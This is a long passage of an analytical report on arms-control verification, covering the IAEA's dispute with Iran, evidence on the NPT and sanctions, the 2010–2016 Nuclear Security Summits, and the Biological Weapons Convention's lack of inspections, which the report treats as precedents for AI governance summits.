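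On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. (The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding a year too late.) Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. It has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones.

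The agency had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons after further enrichment. The bombing damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it also caused the agency to lose track of this stockpile, the material that mattered most. JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* reports that by June 2026 the agency could give no information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts".

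On 10 June 2026 the Board voted 21 to three, with ten abstentions, to demand a full account of Iran's uranium, according to News' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks* (2026). Iran did not provide one. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to three to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

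The Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto a new resolution. Western governments had also used their strongest penalty at the UN a year before the referral, when the Council's earlier sanctions returned.

Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said in September that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. On 19 November, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported Najafi's argument that holding Iran responsible for the lost monitoring blames the victim (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

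His argument has some force, because a government that is bombed a day after a Board vote may conclude that inspectors help its enemies choose targets, and other governments may conclude the same. But the Board's complaint about undeclared sites goes back to 2019, long before the attacks, and the bombing does not prevent Iran from reporting where its uranium is.

### Whether the treaty restrains states

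Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials expected in the 1960s. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the treaty, because governments chose whether to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that some countries never wanted a bomb and gave up nothing by joining, while others abandoned their ambitions under pressure. Both appear in the data as members without weapons, and a government that wanted a bomb has good reason to hide it. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

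Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's known characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. The estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

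Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure, and nobody can measure a government's private wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this, but their checks suggest that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the result. The treaty therefore probably restrains some states, though the size of the effect is much less certain.

American sanctions stopped weapons programmes that had already begun in only three of 22 cases. The failures include Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa. But Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that these cases are a misleading sample, because a government that fears sanctions will not start a programme. Those that go ahead are mostly governments that have little to lose or want a bomb very badly. Fuhrmann compares sanctions to traffic fines, which should be judged partly by the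 people who never speed.

Miller tested the idea on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. Congress passed laws in the 1970s that made American sanctions much more likely, and since then states that depended heavily on the United States for trade, aid or protection have been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan, which had started programmes before the laws existed, gave them up under American pressure.

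Selection bias can make the treaty look more effective than it is, because states with no interest in a bomb join readily. But it makes sanctions look less effective than they are, because it is stubborn states that end up under them.

Other factors may also explain the change that Miller credits to sanctions. The treaty took effect only a few years before the American laws, and Fuhrmann suspects that it caused some of the change. Miller controlled for treaty membership and found a similar pattern, but this cannot capture an effect that the treaty had on every country. Julia Macdonald points out in the same set of reviews that countries exporting nuclear equipment also began to coordinate their restrictions in the mid-1970s. And a country with American troops on its soil may feel less need for a bomb.

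Even if Miller is right, the threat works only on a government that expects to escape sanctions by behaving well. He warned in 2019 that the United States was destroying this expectation. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991 and remained under sanctions. Libya gave up its own in 2003, and eight years later a NATO air campaign helped overthrow its leader. The United States left its agreement with Iran even though Iran had kept to it.

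### The nuclear powers' own promise

The five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear-armed also hold the vetoes in the Security Council. No inspector checks whether they are negotiating disarmament in good faith, and no board can find them in non-compliance. Other treaty members' main opportunity to question them is a review conference, normally held every five years, which adopts its conclusions by consensus.

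The latest review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and ended without an agreed document, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. According to diplomats cited in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted that the text criticise Iran's nuclear programme. Iran refused, and objected that the drafters had dropped a condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its facilities.

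Even if Iran and the United States had settled their dispute, the conference would probably have adopted a text that required very little of the countries with nuclear weapons. The news agency IPS (2026) reported that the final draft had already weakened much of the language on nuclear-armed states' obligations. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blamed the "intransigence" of the five nuclear-weapon states, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) criticized them for resisting serious talk of disarmament.

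The nuclear powers can reply that the number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Most of that reduction followed agreements and pledges between Washington and Moscow, the last of which expired less than three months before the conference. Scheinman (2021) describes a split between members who see slow disarmament as bad faith and those who think disarmament depends on relations between the major powers. Article VI is too vague to settle the argument, since a government can hold talks for decades and claim to be negotiating.

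In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, so only those cases went ahead. In 2016 the judges split eight to eight over Britain, and the court's president used his casting vote to dismiss the case on the ground that the two countries had no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands filed it. So the court never considered whether Britain had negotiated on disarmament in good faith.

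## The Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–2016

IAEA inspectors check whether a government has diverted nuclear material to weapons, but not whether it guards the material against thieves. In Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama announced an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years and promised a summit on nuclear security. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016.

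The Nuclear Security Summits are the closest precedent for the AI summits. Leaders discussed a technology with civil and military uses, made voluntary promises and negotiated no new treaty. But private companies build most frontier models, whereas governments own nuclear material or license its holders. A president who promised to remove the uranium from a research reactor could therefore usually order it done.

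### Why Obama wanted leaders

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium. Terrorists are unlikely to build the large, expensive plants needed to make either, so a group that wanted a bomb would have to steal or buy the material. In an essay in *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018), a report co-published by the Arms Control Association, the American sherpa Laura Holgate writes that more than 50 countries once had such material, often without adequate guards. Much of it was fuel for research reactors at universities and laboratories.

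Officials had worked on nuclear security since the Soviet collapse. Holgate argues that the remaining steps, such as closing a reactor or replacing an established technology, were hard and sometimes expensive, and needed political will at the highest level. Governments had also long treated the security of their nuclear sites as a purely national and often secret matter.

The organisers thought nearly 200 leaders would achieve little together, so they invited about 50 from different regions and with different views on nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan took part, although none has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The organisers also kept disarmament off the agenda because governments were already arguing bitterly about it elsewhere. This made agreement easier, but Holgate acknowledges that limiting the invitations caused lasting resentment.

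### House gifts and gift baskets

Each summit adopted a communiqué by consensus, but most practical results came from promises outside it. The organisers encouraged every leader to bring a "house gift", a specific action that the country would take or had recently completed. Governments chose their own, such as giving up uranium, ratifying a treaty, opening a training centre or giving money to the IAEA.

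In Seoul, groups of countries began to offer "gift baskets", which were joint pledges on subjects such as smuggling or the security of radioactive sources. Any participant could propose one. Each attracted between three and 35 signatories, according to *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016). A reluctant government could stay out of a gift basket, but it could not block or weaken one as it could a communiqué. The Arms Control Association (2014) reported that 42 of the 53 countries in Seoul signed at least one. China and India had signed none by early 2016.

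Leaders also knew that they would meet again in two years, and many governments published progress reports for the next summit. Before the Seoul summit, governments rejected a common reporting form, and some objected to reporting at all on non-binding promises. Still, more than 90 per cent of participants published a report in 2012 and again in 2014, and by the end of the series every country had published at least one. The AI summits have no such reporting practice. The table gives the counts by Kutchesfahani and colleagues.

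| Summit | Countries | National pledges | Gift baskets | Progress reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2010 | 47 | 70+ | None | None |
| Seoul, 2012 | 53 | 100+ | 13 | 49 |
| The Hague, 2014 | 53 | 100+ | 14 | 49 |
| Washington, 2016 | 52 | 100+ | 12 | 51 |

The most ambitious gift basket came from the Hague summit. The IAEA's guidance on nuclear security is only advice, but 35 countries promised to meet its intent in their national rules, undergo peer reviews, and ensure that the people in charge of security were "demonstrably competent". The American energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, called the initiative "the closest thing we have to international standards".

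In October 2014 the IAEA published this pledge as an information circular, INFCIRC/869, which allowed any country to join, including those not invited to the summits. Jordan was the first to join this way, and India and China followed at the 2016 summit. A permanent organisation therefore held the pledge before the summits ended, but the IAEA gained no power to enforce it.

### Ukraine's uranium

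At the first summit, in April 2010, Ukraine promised to remove all highly enriched uranium (HEU) from its territory by 2012. The promise named a material, a place and a date, so it was clear what would count as breaking it. The US National Nuclear Security Administration arranged the removal, and the uranium went to Russia in three shipments, according to The Irish Times' *Nuclear security system still little more than theory*. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list Ukraine as free of HEU from March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit.

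American officials took part in the removal, so other governments did not have to rely on Ukraine's word. The removal was also very hard to reverse. A later Ukrainian government could not have recovered the uranium just by changing its policy, whereas an AI company can rewrite its safety framework at any time.

Two years after the removal, Russia annexed Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. (Cann and colleagues mistakenly put the removal one year before the conflict.) If the uranium had still been in the country, the fighting would have made theft more likely. The summit deserves some credit for the removal because it gave Ukraine a deadline and an audience, but Ukraine would have found its promise much harder to keep without an American programme ready to help.

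### How many pledges governments kept

Governments had completed about 80 per cent of their 2010 pledges before they met again in Seoul, which is the best-known result of the summit series. Cann, Davenport and Balza (2012), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, based this figure on 67 commitments by 30 leaders. A year earlier, the Arms Control Association and its partner had found roughly 60 per cent complete, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which put the number of pledges at just over 50.

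The association's later reports give different figures again. The 2016 edition counts 60 pledges from the first summit, in Washington, and says that governments had fulfilled more than 90 per cent of them by the Seoul summit. The 2018 edition counts more than 70 pledges from the same Washington summit.

The researchers had to decide for themselves what counted as a pledge. In *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation*, Cann (2012) worked from a White House summary and the American national statement. She notes that some countries had completed their commitments before the summit. Britain, for example, had ratified a convention on nuclear terrorism seven months earlier, in September 2009. The 80 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that governments did most of what they announced, but weaker evidence that they did it because of the summit.

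The total for all four summits, more than 935 commitments, should be treated with even more caution. Kutchesfahani and colleagues drew mainly on governments' own progress reports and sent drafts to embassies for correction. They left out work finished before 2010, and recorded which gift baskets each country had signed without judging how well it had carried them out. Their entries include both promises and actions governments had taken, such as hosting IAEA meetings in Algeria. The average of about 18 commitments per country is therefore a better measure of activity than of promises kept.

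### What changed

The physical results are easier to trust. By early 2016, governments had recovered or eliminated more than 1,500 kilograms of HEU and separated plutonium. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of HEU as roughly enough for a bomb, so 1,500 kilograms would make about 60 bombs if all of it were HEU. This is a tiny share of the world's stock of thousands of tonnes. But the summits concentrated on civilian sites, some of them poorly guarded, and a single such site could supply enough material for a bomb.

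Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries that became free of HEU between December 2010 and August 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet on Joint Statement on High-Density Fuel Development* defines "free" as having no more than one kilogram left.

| When they finished | Countries |
|---|---|
| By the Seoul summit | Serbia, Mexico, Ukraine |
| By the Hague summit | Austria, Czech Republic, Vietnam, Hungary |
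| By the second Washington summit | Jamaica, Switzerland, Uzbekistan, Argentina |
| After the last summit | Indonesia, Poland, Ghana |

Serbia, Austria, Jamaica, Uzbekistan and Ghana never took part in the summits, so the meetings cannot explain every case on the list. The United States had been helping countries give up weapons-usable material for years. Kutchesfahani and colleagues also write that only 22 countries still had such material in 2018, down from more than 50, but most of that decline came before Obama's first summit in 2010. Cann and colleagues counted 32 countries in 2010 and 24 at the end of 2015. That drop of eight in six years is a considerable achievement.

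The summits also helped bring stronger treaty obligations into force. The 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally applied mainly to civil material in international transport. In 2005 its members agreed on an amendment that would extend it to domestic use and storage and require countries to protect nuclear facilities from sabotage. Only 34 countries had ratified the amendment before the first summit. Leaders repeatedly promised to ratify it, and it took effect in May 2016, weeks after the last summit.

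Another 82 countries had ratified the amendment by mid-2018, and 52 of them had never attended a summit. The leaders' example may have influenced these 52, or many may have been planning to ratify anyway. The summits' influence is easier to see among the participants. Eighteen had ratified before the first meeting, and by 2018 all but six of the 53 had.

Governments also gave the IAEA more money for nuclear security. Voluntary contributions to its nuclear security fund rose from 18 million euros in 2011 to 47.5 million in 2016, but its regular budget for this work grew only from 4.1 million to 5.4 million. Most of the increase therefore came from donors who could stop giving.

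The IAEA organised foreign experts' reviews of countries' nuclear security only slightly more often during the summit years than before, a smaller increase than the summits' admirers suggest. It organised 27 reviews in the seven years from 2010 to 2016, or nearly four a year, compared with 48 in the previous 14 years, or about three and a half a year.

### What the summits left out

A government that chooses its own pledge can choose something easy or already planned. The summits made no one responsible for judging whether the combined pledges were enough. In 2013, the Arms Control Association and its partner concluded that the largely national efforts were inadequate and that leading governments should build a coherent international system, according to the U.S.-Korea Institute's *2014 Nuclear Security Summit Must Focus On Building an International Nuclear Security Governance System* (2013).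 In 2014, governments declared Obama's four-year goal a success, but only for material in civil programmes.

Most of the world's weapons-usable material is in military programmes, which the summits barely addressed. Before the 2016 meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed that countries with such material sign a joint statement on the importance of guarding it and describe the steps each was taking. Several countries would not sign even this statement, according to the Initiative's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report*. Governments can reasonably keep the details of weapons stores secret, but this leaves other countries little basis for judging whether the stores are secure.

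The amended convention also excludes military material and provides no way to verify that members protect the rest. Kees Nederlof, a former Dutch sherpa, writes in the 2018 report that members of the original convention had to tell the IAEA which laws they had passed to carry it out, but that only a small portion did.

Russia was the only one of the 53 invited countries to decline to attend the 2016 summit. Because the process was voluntary, it offered no way to respond, even though Russia and the United States together hold most of the world's nuclear material. Holgate says that Russia later tried to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits.

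### After leaders stopped meeting

By 2016 the leaders were tired of the series and had agreed that the fourth summit would be the last. They approved action plans for five existing bodies, including the United Nations, the IAEA and Interpol. They also set up a contact group of officials to oversee the commitments, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last nuclear security summit*. *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026) reports that the group had trouble keeping senior officials involved and went dormant during the pandemic.

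The IAEA's ministerial conferences, first held in 2013 and again in December 2016, 2020 and 2024, were the obvious successor. The United States wanted ministers to bring pledges, as leaders had, but Holgate writes that this largely failed in 2016. She found that the countries arguing were mostly those that had been most active at the summits, and that they had gone back to old disputes over funding, military material and disarmament. She therefore does not blame the IAEA's larger membership of about 170 states.

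Her account supports the case for involving leaders, but two years after the last summit she also wrote that working-level officials "often seem to have forgotten about the pledges their leaders made". At the 2024 conference, ministers failed for the first time to agree on a declaration, although more than 70 countries supported a statement by the co-presidents.

Much of the governments' earlier work survived. In The Foreign Service Journal (2026), Holgate calls many of the 935 commitments irreversible. The amended convention also gave its members a reason to keep meeting. They held a review conference in 2022 and adopted a substantive document by consensus, even though Russia had recently invaded Ukraine. A second is due in 2027. New results have been scarcer, and Neakrase counts only two more countries that have eliminated their weapons-usable material since 2016.

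The Nuclear Threat Initiative's index gives the best view of the years since. According to *About the NTI Nuclear Security Index and Radioactive Source Security Assessment*, the index scores the 22 countries with at least one kilogram of weapons-usable material on how well they secure it. The researchers use public information about matters such as laws, international commitments and political stability. They do not inspect sites, so a country with careless guards could still score well.

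In 2023 these countries' median score on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) Nuclear Security Index fell by 2.5 points, the first fall in the index's history, according to NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security*. The latest edition, the *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index*, found a "dramatic deterioration" in the United States and Russia, which hold 79 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material. The South Korean broadcaster SBS reported that the American score fell by ten points to 66 out of 100, the largest drop the index has recorded, and that Russia's fell by seven to 47.

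The index attributes the American decline mainly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's loss of independence under President Trump. Russia has suspended international cooperation and, according to SBS, has produced about 4,000 kilograms of weapons-usable material since 2023. That is more than twice what governments had removed or eliminated by early 2016, though Russia's new material may be harder to steal.

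The end of the summits probably explains only part of this decline. Russia had already refused to attend the last summit, its war in Ukraine disrupted cooperation, and another summit would not necessarily have protected an American regulator from the president. Some improvements continued for years after leaders stopped meeting. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026) reports that more countries began to require joint exercises between guards at nuclear sites and outside forces in the late 2010s and early 2020s. No country has added such a requirement since 2023.

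Cooperation has also narrowed. The United States and Russia founded a group on preventing nuclear terrorism in 2006, and it grew to 89 countries before its work paused after the invasion of Ukraine. Its American-backed successor has 63 members, not including Russia, China or India. However, the Nuclear Threat Initiative identifies 12 countries that have kept improving their own security and helping others, and it sees the 2027 conference as a chance for other governments to follow their example.

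## Biological weapons: a ban without inspections

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention grew out of an American president's decision to give up biological weapons without asking for anything in return. The convention is legally binding, and nearly every country has joined it, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for almost two decades. By contrast, governments kept many of the voluntary pledges they made at the Nuclear Security Summits.

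### Nixon's decision

In the 1960s the United States had a large biological weapons programme, with laboratories in Maryland and a factory in Arkansas. Public anger was mostly about chemicals. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah near a site where the army had tested nerve gas. As Congress began asking questions, President Richard Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons. The White House ordered one in May 1969, and the Pentagon, the State Department, the intelligence agencies and the president's science advisers contributed.

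The review treated biological weapons separately from chemical ones. A nerve gas shell works within minutes, but a biological weapon takes days to make people ill, so it is of little use in battle. The wind may carry the germs elsewhere, and a contagious disease can spread back to the attacker. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Scientists outside the government, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, added that biological weapons were cheap to make, so perfecting them would mainly show poorer countries how to kill on a large scale. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to keep the option of making biological weapons.

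On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He hoped the American example would "contribute to an atmosphere of peace and understanding". *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, contrasts those words with more recent American diplomacy.

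Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone a few months earlier, but the Soviet Union wanted it to ban chemical weapons too, which would have taken much longer. Nixon endorsed the principles of the British draft. His decision to give up biological weapons removed the usual American objection to a ban without inspections, because the United States now lost nothing by signing and a treaty might at least restrain others. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in March 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts that August, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972.

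This reasoning also helps explain why the convention is so weak. American officials thought biological weapons were nearly useless, so they had little reason to fight for inspections that Moscow had long resisted. They wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders also saw little use for the weapons.

### What the convention forbids

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. Because the rule depends on purpose, it has the large advantage of covering germs nobody had thought of in 1972. At a meeting in August 2026, the Brazilian diplomat Frederico Meyer pointed to reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, according to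 CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The convention already forbids making such a virus as a weapon.

The disadvantage of a ban that depends on purpose is that outsiders can rarely tell what the purpose is. A vaccine factory grows dangerous microbes in tanks that could also grow them for bombs, and a defence laboratory may need a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine. Nuclear inspectors can compare the amount of material that enters a plant with the amount that leaves, but this method doesn't work for microbes because they multiply. A government could hide one vial and grow a large stock from it within weeks, so inspectors might find nothing even in a country that was ready to break the ban.

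In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert with equipment bought on the open market, to learn whether terrorists could do the same undetected. The plant produced only harmless relatives of anthrax. American officials considered the project defensive, but they would probably not have accepted that explanation for an identical plant in Iran.

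Members have two ways to deal with a suspected breach (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025). Under Article V, they consult one another to solve problems. Under Article VI, a member can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, and every member must then cooperate. But the treaty's three sponsors, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, all had vetoes in the Council, so each could block an investigation of itself.

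### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

Soviet leaders secretly expanded their biological weapons programme soon after signing the treaty. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its deputy director from 1988, later said it had employed about 30,000 people at some 40 sites, and that one factory in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in a war. The military also had its own laboratories. Historians doubt some of Alibek's technical claims, but other former officials and surviving documents confirm that the programme was huge. Alibek also said that he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon's renunciation was a trick, and there were no inspections that might have shown them otherwise.

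In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people in the Urals, and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB took away hospital records. After reports appeared in the émigré press, the United States asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980 under the convention's consultation article, and Moscow again blamed meat. The United States did not take the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

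The false explanation lasted so long partly because it was plausible. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and people catch it from meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented their account to audiences in the United States, and several American scientists, including Meselson, found it credible.

Better evidence came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Tissue kept by two Russian pathologists showed that the victims had breathed in the spores, not eaten them. Meselson's team then visited the city and worked out where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from a military laboratory, and animals had died in villages further along the same line. The team published its results in 1994, 15 years after the outbreak, whereas an American satellite photograph had been enough to expose the Krasnoyarsk radar.

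Western governments learned about Biopreparat from people who had worked there. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described efforts to make plague that antibiotics could not treat. Washington and London raised Pasechnik's evidence with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990, but only in private, because they wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on other issues, including arms cuts and German reunification.

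Gorbachev's government denied having an offensive programme but let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The visitors saw chambers for testing explosions and far more capacity than defence seemed to need, while their hosts, Alibek among them, insisted that the work was peaceful. A Soviet team that included Alibek visited four American sites that December. Alibek, who defected the next year, says he came home convinced that the United States really had ended its offensive programme.

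### Yeltsin's admission and the visits

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party's chief official in the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the outbreak. In April 1992, as president of Russia, he banned work that broke the convention, and the next month he told a newspaper that the military had caused the deaths. As at Krasnoyarsk, a new leader with little reason to protect his predecessors admitted the truth.

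In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed in Moscow on an arrangement that went far beyond the convention.

1. American and British experts could visit any non-military biological site in Russia at any time, take samples, interview staff and record what they saw.
2. Russian experts would then have the same rights at non-military sites in the other two countries.
3. The three governments would work out rules for visits to military sites.

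They carried out the first two steps. In late 1993 and early 1994 the teams visited nominally civilian plants in Russia and then sites in the United States and Britain, some of which belonged to drug companies. The Russians used their visits to accuse the Americans of keeping their own weapons capacity. The governments never agreed on the third step, and the talks had faded by about 1996. Foreign inspectors have still not entered the military laboratories central to the Soviet programme, including the one in Sverdlovsk.

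Yeltsin's armed forces did not fully keep his promise, and Russian officials have since returned to denying that the country ever had an offensive programme. Since 2021 the US State Department has said in its annual compliance reports that Russia currently has one. Russia rejects this claim, and there is little public evidence for it.

### The inspection protocol

While the trilateral visits were under way, other members of the convention were trying to add inspections to it. Experts assessed 21 possible checks in 1992 and 1993, and formal negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. In the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare sites such as vaccine factories, biodefence facilities and laboratories for the most dangerous germs. Inspectors from a new organisation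 would have paid routine visits to some of them. A member could also have asked for an investigation of any suspicious place, subject to a vote by other governments.

In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft text and said that further drafting could not save it. He argued that it would not catch cheats, because a government would build weapons at a site it had not declared, or clean out a declared plant before visitors arrived. He warned that countries might then trust one another more than they should.

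Supporters replied that the protocol could make cheating harder without catching every cheat. Biopreparat had used civilian plants as cover, and under the protocol such plants would have had to keep false records that could deceive inspectors over repeated visits. UN inspectors in Iraq had shown that this is difficult. They found that Iraq had imported tonnes more nutrients for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used, and in July 1995, after four years of denials, Iraq admitted that it had produced germs for weapons. But these inspectors had far greater powers than the protocol offered and were dealing with a defeated country under sanctions.

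Mahley's other main worry was that visits could expose secrets. Visitors to a biodefence laboratory might learn which diseases American soldiers had no protection against, and visitors to a drug company might learn how it made a valuable product. The United States had more secrets of both kinds to lose than any other country. Under Tóth's text, a host could cover equipment and keep visitors out of some rooms, but both measures also made it easier to hide a weapon. American negotiators had pressed for several of the limits that weakened the inspections, so critics thought it unfair of Washington to complain that the inspections were weak. The American position was at least consistent, since even a small risk to secrets may be too much if a visit is unlikely to find anything.

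The Americans also feared that the protocol would undermine export controls, which some developing countries wanted to dismantle. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists controls on transfers among the issues that remained deeply contested among members in August 2026.

Several delegations wanted to continue without the United States. But the negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025). A protocol without the United States would have left out the world's largest biotechnology industry, but it might have given the other members some practice inspecting one another.

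The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026), shows that intrusive inspections are possible. Inspectors from its organisation in The Hague, the OPCW, confirmed the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, finishing in the United States in July 2023. They also visit commercial chemical plants, which suggests that companies' secrets need not rule out inspections. Their task is easier in one respect than inspecting for biological weapons would be, because an army needs tonnes of a chemical agent and cannot regrow its stock from a vial. But inspectors struggle when a government lies. Syria joined in 2013 and destroyed the stock it had declared, but its forces continued to use chemical weapons. In 2021 the other members suspended its right to vote in the OPCW, a formal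 penalty that the biological convention does not provide for.

### Yearly declarations and a small staff

In 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to confidence-building measures, which are yearly exchanges of information on matters such as their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks. In 1991 they added vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. The Soviet Union took part while Biopreparat was still making weapons.

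In 2024 a record 113 members filed a declaration, about 60 per cent of the total. The BWC Implementation Support Unit reports that 108 of the 189 members had filed for 2025 by 12 September of that year. Participation has improved. According to *BWC confidence building measures*, at most half of the members filed in any year before 2021. The article also notes that the declarations are not legally binding, that members disagree about whether they have to file, and that nobody has the formal task of compiling the answers.

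CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) adds that the forms do not require enough detail to judge whether a country is complying. Members last revised them in 2011, and each government decides whether to publish its answers. Requiring more detail might lead some governments to stop filing. The declarations are still useful inside a government, because health, agriculture and defence officials have to find out what their country's laboratories are doing.

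The convention's only permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which members set up in 2006 to organise meetings, collect the declarations and encourage more countries to join. The unit has no power to inspect anything. In 2022 members agreed to enlarge it from three people to four. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) names five officials and an intern, so the unit may have extra help from outside the agreed budget. The OPCW, by comparison, has about 500 staff.

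### Russia's complaint of 2022

Russia was the first member to use the complaint procedure in Article VI, eight months after it invaded Ukraine. It alleged that the United States was developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The Pentagon had paid to improve laboratories there under a programme originally set up to secure the remains of Soviet weapons work, and the American and Ukrainian governments said the laboratories studied and monitored disease. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the means to investigate.

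Russia had first called a consultative meeting under Article V, held in Geneva in August and September 2022. Members heard the charges and the American and Ukrainian answers but could not agree on a conclusion. In October Russia asked the Security Council to set up a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

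The proposal fell well short of the nine votes it needed, so the three vetoes made no difference. Most members evidently thought the charges weak or did not want to help Russia. But the procedure also failed Ukraine, because without a trusted inspectorate to visit the laboratories and report what was in them, Russia could go on repeating the accusation. The IAEA had filled that role when South Africa needed to convince others that it had given up its nuclear bombs.

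### Trump's AI verification system

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, President Trump said that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had opposed or avoided talks on verification for more than 20 years. Responsible Statecraft reported that Putin's spokesman quickly praised the idea. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised other governments to use the political opening and worry less about the details.

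Trump's plan had very few details. According to The Trench, he spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on biological weapons, and his government published no document explaining the plan. American delegates did not submit a working paper on it when members met to discuss verification in December.

The fullest explanation came at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. Thomas DiNanno of the State Department suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These uses are sensible, but most would help a government police its own territory. DiNanno discussed verification only in his last paragraph and did not mention AI there. The speakers avoided a question about how to make sure that an AI system worked or keep governments' confidence in it.

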